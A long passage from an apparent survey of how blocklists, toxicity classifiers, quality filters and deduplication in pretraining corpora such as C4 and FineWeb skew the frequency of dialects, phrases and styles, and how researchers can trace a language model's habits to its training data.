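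The blocklist was more likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. In a small sample that Dodge and colleagues read, 22% of the removed pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were not offensive or sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. Most of these pages were therefore the kind the list was meant to remove, but it also removed a good deal of ordinary writing about gay people.

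Word lists also remove long pages more often than short ones. C4's list removed about 30 million of 395 million pages. These were 8% of the pages but contained 21% of the words, so the average removed page was more than three times as long as the average page that stayed. Chance alone would produce some of this difference. If one word in 5,000 is on the list, a 400-word page has an 8% chance of containing a listed word, and a 4,000-word page has a 55% chance.

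A blocklist can make an uncommon spelling look like a convention. Suppose 100 posts on a football forum contain a listed swear word, 90 spelled plainly and ten with asterisks. The list removes the 90 and keeps the ten, as long as they contain no other listed word. A researcher would see only the spelling with asterisks and might conclude that football fans censor themselves.

Some corpus builders block websites instead of words. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a list of 4.6 million blocked domains and a score for suspicious words in a page's address. Neither method uses the page's text. For adult content, *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) uses a list that schools normally use to control internet access. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) reports deliberately blocking many harmless sites to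 catch more of the harmful ones.

### Judgments of offence

A classifier can take more of the text into account than a word list. Google trained its Perspective API on forum comments that annotators had labelled for profanity, insults, threats and attacks on people's identity. It scores each text from 0 to 1. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* calls it far more accurate than word lists, but warns that it flags some neutral text and reflects its annotators' values.

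Those annotators saw only the comments, with no information about the writers. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) shows what can go wrong. Speakers of African American Language (AAL) understand "I saw his ass yesterday" as an inoffensive way of saying "I saw him yesterday", but Perspective scored the first sentence at 95% for toxicity and the second at 6%. It also scored a greeting at 90% when the greeting contained a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed for use among themselves.

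Sap and colleagues examined two collections of tweets, about 25,000 and 100,000, that paid annotators had labelled. In both, the more a tweet's vocabulary resembled AAL, the more likely annotators were to label it offensive or abusive (correlations of 0.42 and 0.35). These correlations could partly reflect how researchers chose the tweets. The smaller collection, for instance, began with a search for terms from a hate speech database.

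Classifiers trained on these labels made the problem worse. Among tweets that the annotators had considered inoffensive, the classifier trained on the smaller collection labelled 46.3% of those in AAL as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. It made the opposite mistake more often with white-aligned English, labelling 7.9% of the offensive or hateful tweets as harmless, compared with 1.1% in AAL. The classifier had apparently learned to treat AAL as a sign of offence.

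The gap was smaller when Sap and colleagues grouped tweets by users' self-reported race. The same classifier gave tweets by African American users an average 20.0% probability of being offensive, compared with 13.5% for white users. Many African Americans write in AAL only some of the time, or never. Calling the gap a bias assumes that the two groups' tweets are equally offensive on average, which Sap and colleagues say they did not test.

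In one experiment, annotators judged whether tweets could offend anyone. Without further information, they said yes to tweets in AAL 42.5% of the time. That fell to 33.1% when they knew the likely dialect and to 30.1% when the instructions asked them to consider the writer's likely race. Some annotators may only have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, and 75% described themselves as white. Still, the same words received different labels depending on what annotators believed about the writer, so it matters what annotators know, whether they are people or language models used in place of people.

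### Filters that disagree

Two toxicity filters can remove quite different texts. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran several filters on sentences from Common Crawl that named a person listed in Wikidata. A classifier used for Dolma flagged 2,649 sentences and one used for The Pile flagged 2,155, but the second flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the first did. Perspective, with a cutoff of 0.8, flagged 459.

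The word lists and toxicity classifiers generally removed a larger share of the mentions of women than of men. C4's word list removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of the mentions of Western men. This changed the balance only slightly, from 26.0 to 25.5 mentions of Western women for every 100 of Western men. The gap in removal rates also reflects subject matter, since pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women in flagged sentences. The effect on C4 itself may be larger because its builders removed whole pages rather than sentences.

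Quality filters cannot replace toxicity filters. A classifier trained on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences but more than 90% of those the toxicity filters had flagged. Prose about a massacre or a sex scandal can closely resemble an encyclopedia article.

It has also become harder to find out which filter a developer used. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and related datasets and found that recent ones tend to describe filtering only in general terms and to withhold the scripts.

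### African American Language in twelve corpora

Dodge and colleagues sorted pages by variety of English with the same word-based detector that Blodgett and O'Connor had used on tweets. C4's blocklist removed 42% of the pages labelled as AAL and 32% of those labelled as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those labelled as white-aligned English. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) extended the count to 12 mainly English corpora, including C4 with and without its blocklist.

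| Corpus | Documents labelled AAL |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | 0.18% |
| RefinedWeb | 0.12% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| C4 without its blocklist | 0.11% |
| The Pile | 0.08% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| OpenWebText | 0.03% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| Dolmino mix (for OLMo 2) | 0.03% |
| OLMo mix (for OLMo 2) | 0.02% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.01% |
| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

The share of documents in African American Language (AAL) is 200 times as high in RedPajama-v2, which is relatively lightly filtered, as in FineWeb-Edu. (The RedPajama-v2 figure comes from a sample and could be off by half.) C4's blocklist explains only a little of the scarcity, because AAL made up just 0.11% of documents even in the version of C4 without the blocklist. FineWeb-Edu's quality classifier had a much larger effect. The share was about thirty times as high in FineWeb, the dataset it filtered, so it must have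 kept AAL documents at roughly a thirtieth of the average rate.

Deas and colleagues call African American Language (AAL) underrepresented relative to the US population. That comparison doesn't show how much AAL the filters removed, because the corpora include English from other countries and many AAL speakers use other varieties when they write online.

The detector is also unreliable on individual texts. Three native speakers of AAL with a background in linguistics or computational linguistics read 1,054 texts from C4 that the detector had labelled as AAL. They often found no features of AAL.

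| Detector's probability that a text is AAL | Texts with AAL features, according to the readers |
|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 44.7% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 36.3% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 36.7% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 30.9% |
| Above 0.9 | 23.0% |

The detector was least accurate on the texts it was most confident about. Many of the texts without AAL features were lists of search terms and names of artists such as Lil Wayne. Others were in different varieties, including Hawaiian Creole, that share some features with AAL. The 42% removal rate therefore applies to a mixture of AAL and other text. The percentages in the table of corpora probably include many false matches too, but they can't simply be halved to correct for this, because the readers didn't look for AAL in the texts the detector had labelled as something else.

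### Lyrics, marketing and imitation

Even the texts that contain AAL features may be a poor sample of how its speakers write. The readers judged that 51% of such texts in C4 were unlikely to be by a native speaker. About 36% of all the texts with AAL features seemed machine-made, and about 15% seemed to be by people imitating AAL. The imitations included posts by companies, one of which told readers to "Ball out by clicking the link below", and forum posts that exaggerated the dialect.

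These judgments may be too harsh, and people may have written some of the 36 texts. In earlier work by the same group, annotators judged 21% of AAL texts by real people to be unnatural or probably not written by a person.

Song lyrics are another source. About 12% of the C4 documents labelled AAL shared a run of eight tokens with a large collection of hip-hop lyrics. Deas and colleagues consider this an underestimate, since the collection is incomplete and respelled words don't match. But an everyday phrase can be eight tokens long, so some matches may be accidental. Without the blocklist the figure was nearly 15%, so the list removed lyrics at a higher rate than other documents labelled AAL.

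Such a corpus contains very little AAL, and much of it comes from performances or advertisements. If a model trained on the corpus produces AAL that resembles rap lyrics or soft-drink advertisements, it has learned a real pattern in the corpus, but not one of everyday conversation among AAL speakers. Adding more text from the same sources would increase the amount of AAL but would not make it more representative.

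The blocklist also changed which grammatical features looked typical of AAL. Deas and colleagues used a separate classifier to find 17 constructions, such as the habitual "be" in "He be driving" and the missing verb in "he running". The blocklist made all 17 rarer, but some more than others. The missing verb was the most frequent construction before filtering and much less prominent afterwards. The blocklist doesn't check grammar, so this presumably happened because sentences such as "he running" often appeared on pages with listed words. Someone who ranked the constructions by their frequency in C4 would mistake the filter's effect for a fact about the dialect.

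Deas and colleagues suggest that the change may affect speakers differently depending on their region or class. The blocklist doesn't cause every oddity, though. Plurals without "-s" are fairly common among AAL speakers but extremely rare even in C4 without the blocklist.

### Filters or sources

Deas and colleagues then ran 16 filters on RedPajama-v2 documents that the detector had confidently labelled as AAL or as White Mainstream English, the variety associated with white Americans. The filters included language identifiers, toxicity classifiers and quality filters. Thirteen of the 16 gave AAL lower scores on average. Two of the three exceptions were trained with Wikipedia as an example of good text, even though White Mainstream English is common there.

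This result is weaker evidence than it looks. All the documents had a detector probability of at least 0.8, but in C4 the readers found AAL features in fewer than a third of such texts. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, many of the low scores went to lists of search terms, which a filter ought to reject. The AAL documents were also about a third shorter on average. The researchers compared average scores, which don't show how many documents would fail a particular cutoff.

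A further experiment avoided some of these problems by using AAL from known sources: transcribed conversations, tweets and hip-hop lyrics. The conversations are the closest of the three to everyday speech, and 11 of the 16 filters were more likely to keep them than the tweets or lyrics. Twelve were more likely to keep tweets than lyrics. But few transcripts of such conversations are online, and Deas and colleagues conclude that the supply of sources may matter more than the filters.

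The low share of AAL in RedPajama-v2 also suggests that the supply of AAL is small. Even with no filters after crawling and language identification, a builder would have a corpus with very little AAL, much of it probably from entertainment sites. But the RedPajama-v2 counts come after those two steps, and a language identifier that mistakes AAL for another language would make the supply look smaller than it is.

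### What filtering does to a model

Toxicity filters do achieve their main purpose. The readers for *Data Caricatures* judged C4 to have a lower share of inappropriate and stereotyping texts with the blocklist than without it, though they hardly agreed on which texts these were. *A Pretrainer's Guide* reports that, among 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on differently filtered data, those trained on heavily filtered text produced the least toxic text.

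Those models were also the worst at recognizing toxic text after further training on that task, which matters if a model will be used to moderate a forum. They did worse on most kinds of question answering too. The table shows the average change for models trained on versions of C4.

| Pages removed | Text left | Change in question answering |
|---|---|---|
| The least toxic pages | 92% | +1.7% |
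| None | 100% | 0 |
| Toxicity score above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |

Stricter filters also left less text to learn from, which could explain part of the decline but probably not all of it, since removing the least toxic 8% of the text improved the results. The filters may also have removed useful writing. Among the sources in The Pile, books had the most profane and sexual content but scored high for quality, so a toxicity filter may discard a good novel because of its dialogue.

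In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) kept the amount of C4 constant, so that no clean text was lost, and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They trained one-billion-parameter models on text that was between 0% and 25% 4chan. More 4chan made the models better at recognizing toxic text, and a moderate amount improved their general knowledge. Adding 4chan also made the models write more toxic text.

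The researchers then tried to reduce that toxicity by steering the models, shifting their internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity as they generated text. With strong steering, the models whose training data included a moderate amount of 4chan became less toxic than the model trained only on C4. With larger amounts of 4chan, toxicity rose again.

Li and colleagues explain this by how a model stores features of text. Think of each feature i as a direction v_i of length 1 in the model's internal space. The entanglement of feature i is

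E_i = max |v_i · v_j|,

taken over all other features j. It is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. A model usually has more features than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. If toxicity overlaps with, say, informality, steering away from toxicity also makes the model more formal. In a toy model with 12 features and four dimensions, a feature became less entangled as more examples of it appeared in training.

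The claim to have settled whether builders should filter out toxic text goes too far. The experiments used small models, with only two trained for each mixture, and all the toxic text came from one forum. The posts were also informal and conversational, so some of the benefit may have come from adding a kind of text that C4 lacked, rather than from its toxicity. Anyone who uses the base model without steering it also gets the added toxicity.

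Builders could also alter toxic text instead of removing it. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) proposes this and trains models on the altered text. This might preserve subjects that a blocklist would remove, but the corpus would then contain some sentences that nobody wrote, which is a different problem for anyone studying it.

### Testing a toxicity filter

C4 is unusually convenient for testing the blocklist's effects because Dodge and colleagues released it with and without the blocklist applied. A researcher can divide a feature's count in the filtered version by its count in the unfiltered version to get its retention rate. She should do this separately for each grammatical construction and compare pages of similar length, since long pages are more likely to contain a listed word.

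She also needs speakers of the variety to read random samples from both versions without knowing which version each sample came from. They can say whether a text contains AAL, whether it seems to be by a native speaker, and whether it is a lyric, an advertisement or everyday writing. Here is how 1,000 pages that a detector labelled AAL might divide, using invented numbers.

| Kind of page | Without the blocklist | With the blocklist | Kept |
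|---|---|---|---|
| Lyrics | 300 | 60 | 20% |
| Lists of artists and search terms | 300 | 210 | 70% |
| Everyday writing in AAL | 400 | 310 | 77.5% |
| All pages labelled AAL | 1,000 | 580 | 58% |

The list removes 42% of the labelled pages, the rate Dodge and colleagues found for C4, but less than a quarter of the everyday writing among them. Everyday writing therefore rises from 40% of the labelled pages to 53% of those that remain. With other numbers, its share could fall while the overall removal rate stayed at 42%.

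The readers should also see some pages that the detector did not label AAL, to find out what it misses. In *Data Caricatures*, readers mostly agreed on whether a text had AAL features, but agreed no more than expected by chance on whether it was stereotyping, so it makes sense to combine answers about features and report views on stereotypes separately.

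## What deduplication does to repeated phrases

The filters described so far score each page separately, but deduplication compares pages with one another, so whether a text stays in a corpus depends on what else is on the web. This affects phrase counts, since a phrase may be common because many people wrote it or because one person wrote it and thousands of pages copied it.

### How programs find copies

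The simplest method removes exact copies. A program computes a short fingerprint of each document's text and keeps one document per fingerprint. A copy with a different date at the top has a different fingerprint, so this method misses it.

Most builders find near-duplicates with MinHash, which estimates how many short word sequences two documents share. FineWeb's version uses every run of five consecutive words. The similarity s of two documents is the number of distinct runs found in both, divided by the number found in at least one. A 104-word notice has 100 runs. Changing one word in the middle alters five of them, so the old and new versions share 95 runs out of 105, and s is 0.90. Three scattered changes lower s to 85/115, or 0.74.

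Comparing every pair of documents in a large corpus would take too long, so the program compares summaries. A hash function gives each run a number that looks random but is always the same for the same run, and the program records the lowest number in each document. The lowest number across two documents is equally likely to belong to any of their runs. The documents' lowest numbers match only if both documents contain that run, which happens with probability s.

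FineWeb's builders repeat this with 112 hash functions, divided into b = 14 groups of r = 8. Two documents match if all eight numbers agree in at least one group. All eight agree in a given group with probability s^r, so the probability of a match is

1 − (1 − s^r)^b.

At s = 0.75, s⁸ is about 0.10. The chance that no group agrees is then 0.90¹⁴, or about 0.23, which leaves a 77% chance of a match. At s = 0.80 the chance is 92%, and at s = 0.50 it is 5%.

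Matches also chain. If A and B both match C, all three join one cluster, and FineWeb keeps one document from each cluster at random. This can remove text that different people wrote. Suppose thousands of users each write a 50-word post on a site that puts the same 200-word notice under every post, and text extraction leaves the notice in. Two such pages share about 200 of 300 runs, so they have a 43% chance of matching directly. Chaining would put most of the pages in a single cluster, and the corpus would lose most of the posts.

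Other methods remove repeated passages and leave the rest of each document. One splits documents into lines, sentences or paragraphs and keeps one copy of each. Another sorts every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it, which puts identical passages next to each other.

Sorting a whole corpus at once takes a lot of computation, so builders often divide it into parts and look for copies only within each part. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, calculated the effect on a passage with C copies scattered at random over N parts. If the program deletes every copy that shares a part with another copy, each has a probability of (1 − 1/N)^(C−1) of being kept. With 100 parts, about 37 copies of a passage that had 100 would remain, but probably none of a passage that had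 1,000, so the passage that was ten times as common on the web would be rarer in the corpus.

### Why builders remove copies

Dataset builders removed some duplicates before 2021, but current practice comes largely from *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021). The paper applied MinHash and the sorting method to C4 and three other datasets. C4's makers had already removed some duplicates, but one 61-word sentence of wedding design advice still appeared 61,036 times. Repeated passages of at least 50 tokens made up 7.2% of C4 and 19.4% of a collection of news articles. Much of the near-duplicate text in C4 came from templates, such as flight advertisements that differed only in cities and dates. Many near-duplicates in the news collection were the same article published on several sites.

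Lee and colleagues then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each of three versions of C4. They had each model generate 100,000 texts without a prompt and measured how many of the generated tokens were in a passage of at least 50 tokens copied exactly from the training data.

| Training text | Copied tokens after one pass through the data |
|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.926% |
| Near-duplicate documents removed | 0.189% |
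| Repeated passages removed | 0.138% |

Deduplication therefore cut verbatim copying at least tenfold but did not end it. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) examined the same models and suggests that any method fast enough for a large corpus will miss some duplicates. When a model repeats a stock sentence, the cause may still be a single page that appears many times in the training data.

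The method relies on Lee and colleagues' argument that two documents rarely express an idea in identical words unless one derives from the other or both quote the same source. This is reasonable for long passages but not for short ones, and they chose their minimum match length accordingly. Matches of under ten tokens were common. They read a number of 25-token matches, found no accidental ones, and doubled the length to 50 to be safe. At that length, the program does not remove short repeated phrases such as "sorry for your loss".

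### Copies across crawls

*The FineWeb Datasets* reports that removing more duplicates did not improve the corpus as much as its builders expected. They first ran MinHash across all 96 crawls, starting with the newest and working backwards. This removed up to 90% of the text in the oldest crawls, and a model trained on the result was hardly better than one trained on text with the duplicates left in.

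To find out why, they trained two models on text from one 2013 crawl. One was trained on the 31 billion tokens that deduplication had kept, and the other on the text it had removed, after that text was deduplicated by itself. The model trained on the removed text did better. They inspected the data and found more advertisements, lists of keywords and badly formatted pages in the text that had been kept.

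A likely reason is that good pages tend to stay online. If a page from 2013 was still online in 2023, the program kept the 2023 copy and deleted the older one. The 2013 crawl was left with pages that had vanished or changed, and with junk that was unique because software had generated it. A researcher who sorted such a corpus by crawl date might conclude that people wrote much worse in 2013.

FineWeb deduplicates each crawl separately, which left 20 trillion tokens and gave better results than deduplicating across all crawls. But a page can appear once in each crawl for as long as it stays online, so phrase counts in FineWeb partly reflect how long pages lasted. In a test that kept only one document per web address, 71.5% of the tokens disappeared.

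Newer corpora often remove duplicates across all crawls but record how many there were. *LLM360 K2* (2025) explains that some copying may be an indirect sign of quality, so builders should be able to weight documents by their number of copies. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), in *FineWeb2*, describe an earlier scheme with hand-chosen weights that repeats a document three times if it had a few duplicates, eight times if it had several hundred, and ten times if it had over a thousand. A document with 900 copies on the web would count less than three times as much as one with three copies.

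For FineWeb2, which covers more than 1,000 languages, Penedo and colleagues checked how often their filtering rules rejected documents with different numbers of copies. In French, the rules rejected documents with no copies and documents with the most copies at above-average rates. Documents in the copy-count range with the lowest rejection rate appear ten times in training, and those in ranges with above-average rejection appear once. Penedo and colleagues call this step rehydration, and Turki and colleagues used it in their experiments with quality classifiers. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) describes weights for a European Portuguese corpus that rise with the number of copies, up to a cap.

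These weights improve models, but they don't restore the original frequencies. In FineWeb2, the weights also depend on the filtering rules. If the rules favor a style, they remove more of the pages that lack it, and then they affect which of the remaining pages appear ten times in the training data.

### What counts as one act of writing

Whether a researcher should count one copy or ten thousand depends on what she treats as one act of writing. For most claims about how people write, it is an occasion when someone chose the words. By that definition, ten thousand sites with the same privacy notice count as one act, because one author chose the words and the site owners only decided to have a notice. Ten thousand people who write "sorry for your loss" have each made a choice, since any of them could have written "my condolences" instead. If they use the phrase partly because they expect others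 to use and recognize it, they are following a convention.

Deduplication programs have no information about who chose the words. The table shows how many of 10,000 copies each method would leave if it worked as intended.

| Repeated text | Removing near-duplicate documents | Removing passages of 50 tokens or more | Removing repeated lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 200-word privacy notice on a page of its own | 1 | 1 | 1 |
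| The same notice below 10,000 long, different articles | 10,000 | 1 | 1 |
| "Sorry for your loss" inside a sentence in 10,000 different letters | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| "Sorry for your loss" on its own line in 10,000 different letters | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |

Removing only long repeated passages gives the right count of acts in all four cases. Removing near-duplicate documents overcounts the notice when it appears alongside other text, and removing repeated lines can reduce a convention to a single example.

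Some corpus builders do remove short units. *BaichuanSEED* (2024) describes deleting sentences that are extremely frequent across documents and calls most of them "meaningless junk data". This filter could also delete ordinary sentences that people often write, such as "Thank you for your help", even if most of what it deletes is junk. In an experiment for FineWeb, keeping only one copy of each line removed 77.8% of the tokens and made the resulting model worse.

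Wang and colleagues at Tencent examined what such methods delete. The segments repeated most often were mainly menus, copyright statements and advertisements, while less frequent ones included quotations and ordinary paragraphs. Short segments were more varied than long ones and included common phrases, which may arise independently, so they warn against removing "legitimate linguistic reuse". Their own method keeps more copies of a segment if it is short or rare. On FineWeb-Edu, it had the best overall test results of the methods they compared, but such tests don't measure whether everyday phrases kept their natural frequency.

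Removing repeated passages can also misrepresent a practice by deleting only part of the evidence for it. Lee and colleagues point out that credits often recur across documents, so a program may remove a credit and keep the text it accompanies. If every blogger on a recipe network ends borrowed recipes with the same long acknowledgement, only one copy might survive. A researcher could then conclude that these bloggers have no norm of crediting their sources.

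### Whether copies are evidence of usage

The wedding sentence contains "believe me", so it adds 61,036 occurrences of that phrase to C4. Together they are no better evidence of how often writers use "believe me" than a single copy would be, because the copies are not independent. A researcher who treated them as 61,036 observations would be far too confident in her estimate.

Some linguists would object to counting only choices. On the usage-based view of grammar, which Joan Bybee did much to develop, a sequence of words becomes easier to recall and use as a unit each time a person hears, reads or says it, so repetition helps make a formula conventional. Ten thousand copies of "we value your privacy" give readers ten thousand chances to learn the phrase, whoever wrote it, and some readers may then use it. A corpus that keeps only one copy leaves out the repetition that made the phrase familiar.

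Both arguments can hold because they apply to different claims. A claim about how many people choose a wording should be based on a count of writers, and a claim about how familiar it is should be based on how often people encounter it. A claim about what a model has learned should be based on how often the wording occurs in its training text, including any repeats the builders added.

But the usage-based argument supports counting copies only if people read them. Few people read privacy notices to the end, and the 61,036 pages with the same advice on wedding design probably had few readers. Raw counts of copies on the web are therefore weak evidence of how often people read a phrase, as well as of how often writers choose it.

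### When one source looks like general usage

Deduplication can also remove too little, leaving copies that make one source's wording look like common usage. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues found this on a large scale in Chinese. They compared 189 million Chinese documents from CulturaX, an open corpus that its builders had already deduplicated, with about 530,000 newspaper articles based on government scripts and 199,000 articles from an app that distributes officially approved content.

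About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, shared enough wording with these articles to count as a match, 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. The share was as high as 24% among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, but close to the average among documents about football or the weather.

Ordinary deduplication would miss most of this overlap. Waight and colleagues counted two documents as matching if the cosine similarity of their five-word runs was at least 0.2. If two documents are equally long and neither repeats a run, a cosine of 0.2 means that they share a fifth of their runs, so their Jaccard similarity, s, is about 0.11. FineWeb's MinHash settings would match about one in three million such pairs.

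Counting websites would not reveal the common source either, because the official wording had spread to many sites beyond the known government and news domains, which accounted for only 12% of the matching documents. A researcher who found the wording across thousands of sites might conclude that Chinese people generally write about politics this way, although a small number of officials may have chosen the words.

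Models also memorize this wording. Waight and colleagues gave commercial models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of the official articles. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases from memory, at least as high a rate as for phrases typical of the rest of the corpus.

Some official wording on the web may not be copied. A local official may write a set phrase herself because she expects her superiors to look for it, which would make the phrase a convention or a norm. Waight and colleagues note that when two texts match, either may have copied the other, or both may have used a third. But the people who checked the matches generally suspected copying, so most of the 3.1 million documents are poor evidence that writers chose the wording independently.

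Corpus builders sometimes add copies deliberately. The Pile's builders repeated some sources, and *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) reports that 139 million of its documents belong to only 64.6 million groups of identical texts. A phrase may be common in The Pile because the builders valued the source it came from.

### Counting before and after removal

To find out how deduplication affected a phrase, a researcher should count it in the corpus before and after. She should also count the different sites it appears on and, where pages name them, the different authors. As the Chinese case shows, she also needs to check whether the surrounding text differs, because people who copy a notice usually copy the words around the phrase, while people who use a formula fit it into their own sentences.

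Here are invented results for a method that removes repeated passages of at least 50 tokens. "Different contexts" is the number of distinct combinations of the ten words before the phrase and the ten after it.

| Phrase | Uses before | Uses after | Sites before | Different contexts before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sorry for your loss" | 10,000 | 9,400 | 2,500 | 9,100 |
| "we value your privacy" | 10,000 | 300 | 9,800 | 250 |
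| "brilliant ideas would be perfect" | 10,000 | 5 | 12 | 3 |

The privacy phrase appears on more sites than the other two, but the number of contexts shows that nearly all its uses come from a few hundred texts. Only "sorry for your loss" appears to be the choice of thousands of writers, and she would still want to check that a few very active people didn't write most of the messages.

Templates can inflate the count of different contexts a phrase appears in. If a funeral company's website puts a different name into the same message each time, every copy will look like a new context. A researcher can avoid this by replacing names, dates and numbers with placeholders before comparing the surrounding words.

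She shouldn't use a small random sample of documents, because it will miss most copies of any text. In a simulation for FineWeb, every document in a 20-trillion-token corpus had 100 copies, but almost every document in a random sample of one billion tokens appeared only once. She should instead search the whole crawl for a few chosen phrases and collect every page that contains them. The cluster sizes recorded in corpora such as FineWeb2 give the number of copies with less work, but they don't show which sites the copies were on.

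## Tracing a model's habit to authors, filters or later training

Counting a phrase before and after a filter shows how the filter changed its frequency in the corpus. If a chatbot habitually uses the phrase, researchers also have to count it in the model's output after pretraining and again after post-training, since either stage could have made it more or less common.

### One habit measured in five places

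Suppose an assistant often ends its sentences with a participial clause, as in "The town rebuilt the bridge, restoring access to the market." A researcher counts these clauses in five places to find out where the habit comes from. The rates below are invented.

| Where she counts | Clauses per 1,000 words | Ratio to the line above |
|---|---|---|
| Reference sample of human writing | 2 | |
| Unfiltered crawl | 1 | 0.5 |
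| Filtered corpus | 3 | 3 |
| Base model's output | 3 | 1 |
| Assistant's output | 9 | 3 |

The assistant uses the clause 4.5 times as often as people do. This overall ratio is the product of the four steps, because the rates in the middle cancel out:

assistant / people = (crawl / people) × (filtered corpus / crawl) × (base model / filtered corpus) × (assistant / base model) = 0.5 × 3 × 1 × 3 = 4.5.

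Collection halved the rate, perhaps because menus and product lists add words to a crawl without adding such clauses. The filters then tripled it, and post-training tripled it again. A researcher who compared only human writing with the final model might attribute the whole difference to post-training. If she compared human writing with the base model, she would see a ratio of 1.5 and miss the halving and the tripling. If all four ratios were close to 1, the model would be repeating what the authors do.

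The product tracks how the rate changed but doesn't prove what caused the change. If post-training multiplies whatever rate the base model has, then with a neutral filter the assistant would write 3 of these clauses per thousand words instead of 9. But if the people who compared answers preferred about 9 per thousand, post-training might have produced that rate from any base model, and the filter would have made no difference to the final rate. Telling these cases apart requires changing the filter or the post-training and measuring the rate again.

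If one of the middle rates is wrong, the product stays the same, but she will attribute the change to the wrong step. Suppose her parser misses half the clauses in the crawl because the text is messy, so the true rate there is 2. Then collection didn't change the rate, and the filters raised it by only 50%.

She also needs enough examples. A clause that occurs 3 times per thousand words would appear about 1,500 times in a thousand outputs of 500 words. A phrase that occurs once in 100,000 words would appear about five times, too few to tell whether its rate has doubled.

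### Comparing like with like

The mix of genres can change between two measurements. Suppose the clause occurs once per thousand words in forum posts and five times in reports, and that forum posts make up 90% of the words in the crawl but 40% of those in the filtered corpus, with reports making up the rest. Selection raises the overall rate from 1.4 to 3.4, although the filter changed neither genre. If a researcher then asks a base model for reports and gets a rate of 5, training will appear to have raised the rate by about half, even though the model's reports use the clause exactly as often as those in the corpus. She should compare the model's reports only with the reports in the corpus.

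Measuring how often writers choose one form over another reduces the influence of subject matter. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) uses 1,813 pairs of American and British forms, such as words ending in "-og" and "-ogue". How often people write about catalogs affects the number of times "catalog" appears, but it shouldn't much affect the share of writers who choose "catalog" over "catalogue".

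The human sample should date from before late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) found that the variance of linguistic complexity in online writing dropped sharply when ChatGPT appeared, and that higher use of language models continued to predict lower variance afterwards. This is an association, but it is enough to make recent baselines suspect. If an assistant that uses the clause nine times per thousand words wrote a fifth of the "human" sample, the rate there would be 3.4 instead of 2, and the overall ratio would fall from 4.5 to about 2.6. A base model trained on recent crawls may also have learned an earlier assistant's habits from web pages.

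Style varies even within a clean sample of human writing, so a gap between model and human text that looks large on its own may be no bigger than the change from one page of a novel to the next. To account for this, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, take two consecutive passages from each human text. They divide the average difference between model and human by the standard error of the difference between the two human passages.

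Sampling settings affect how often a model produces a construction. A program that samples text from a model usually applies a temperature T, which replaces each next-token probability p with p^(1/T) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.7, a common setting, two options with probabilities of 75% and 25% become 83% and 17%. A rare construction can therefore become rarer in the output even if the model learned its frequency correctly. When comparing the corpus with the base model, the researcher should use a temperature of 1.

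Getting comparable text from a base model is harder, because it may continue "Write a report on flood defenses" with a list of other essay titles. The researcher can give it the opening of a real report and count clauses in the continuation. This fixes the genre, but the opening also gives the model evidence of how often its author uses the clause. Or she can start the model with a single token, which doesn't steer it but produces a mix of the genres in the corpus.

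Base models can also get stuck repeating the same text. In one comparison, a base version of Llama 3 used the name "Deborah" 52 times as often as people did, largely because one document repeated it 308 times. Counting the share of documents that contain a feature, as well as its total, guards against mistaking one document's repetition for a general habit.

An assistant normally receives its prompt in a chat template, a fixed layout of markers that separate the user's words from its own. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that these markers make outputs more alike, even at high temperatures. Comparing a base model without the template to an assistant with it therefore measures the combined effect of the template and the training. Researchers can estimate the template's share by also giving the assistant the prompt without the template.

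### From filtered corpus to base model

In theory, a model that predicts its corpus perfectly has a ratio of 1 at this step. Mansour and Heckel tested the weaker but more general claim that a corpus leaves recognizable traces in the text of a model trained on it.

They first trained a small classifier to identify whether a passage came from C4, RefinedWeb or FineWeb. It was right 74.8% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. To find out what it relied on, they altered passages from C4 and FineWeb and trained classifiers on the altered text.

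| Version of the C4 and FineWeb passages | Accuracy (guessing gives 50%) |
|---|---|
| Original | 87.4% |
| Rewritten sentence by sentence, same layout | 83.2% |
| Rewritten more freely | 79.5% |
| Rewritten with little formatting | 66.0% |
| Original wording without line breaks or list markers | 72.4% |
| Word counts only, with a simpler method | 63.5% |

Formatting explains much of the classifier's success. Removing it lowers the score by 15 points, but the classifier still does much better than guessing on a continuous block of text. Vocabulary alone separates the corpora to some extent. For other corpora, subject matter helps too. FineWeb-Edu contains so much science and education that a guess based on topic would often be right.

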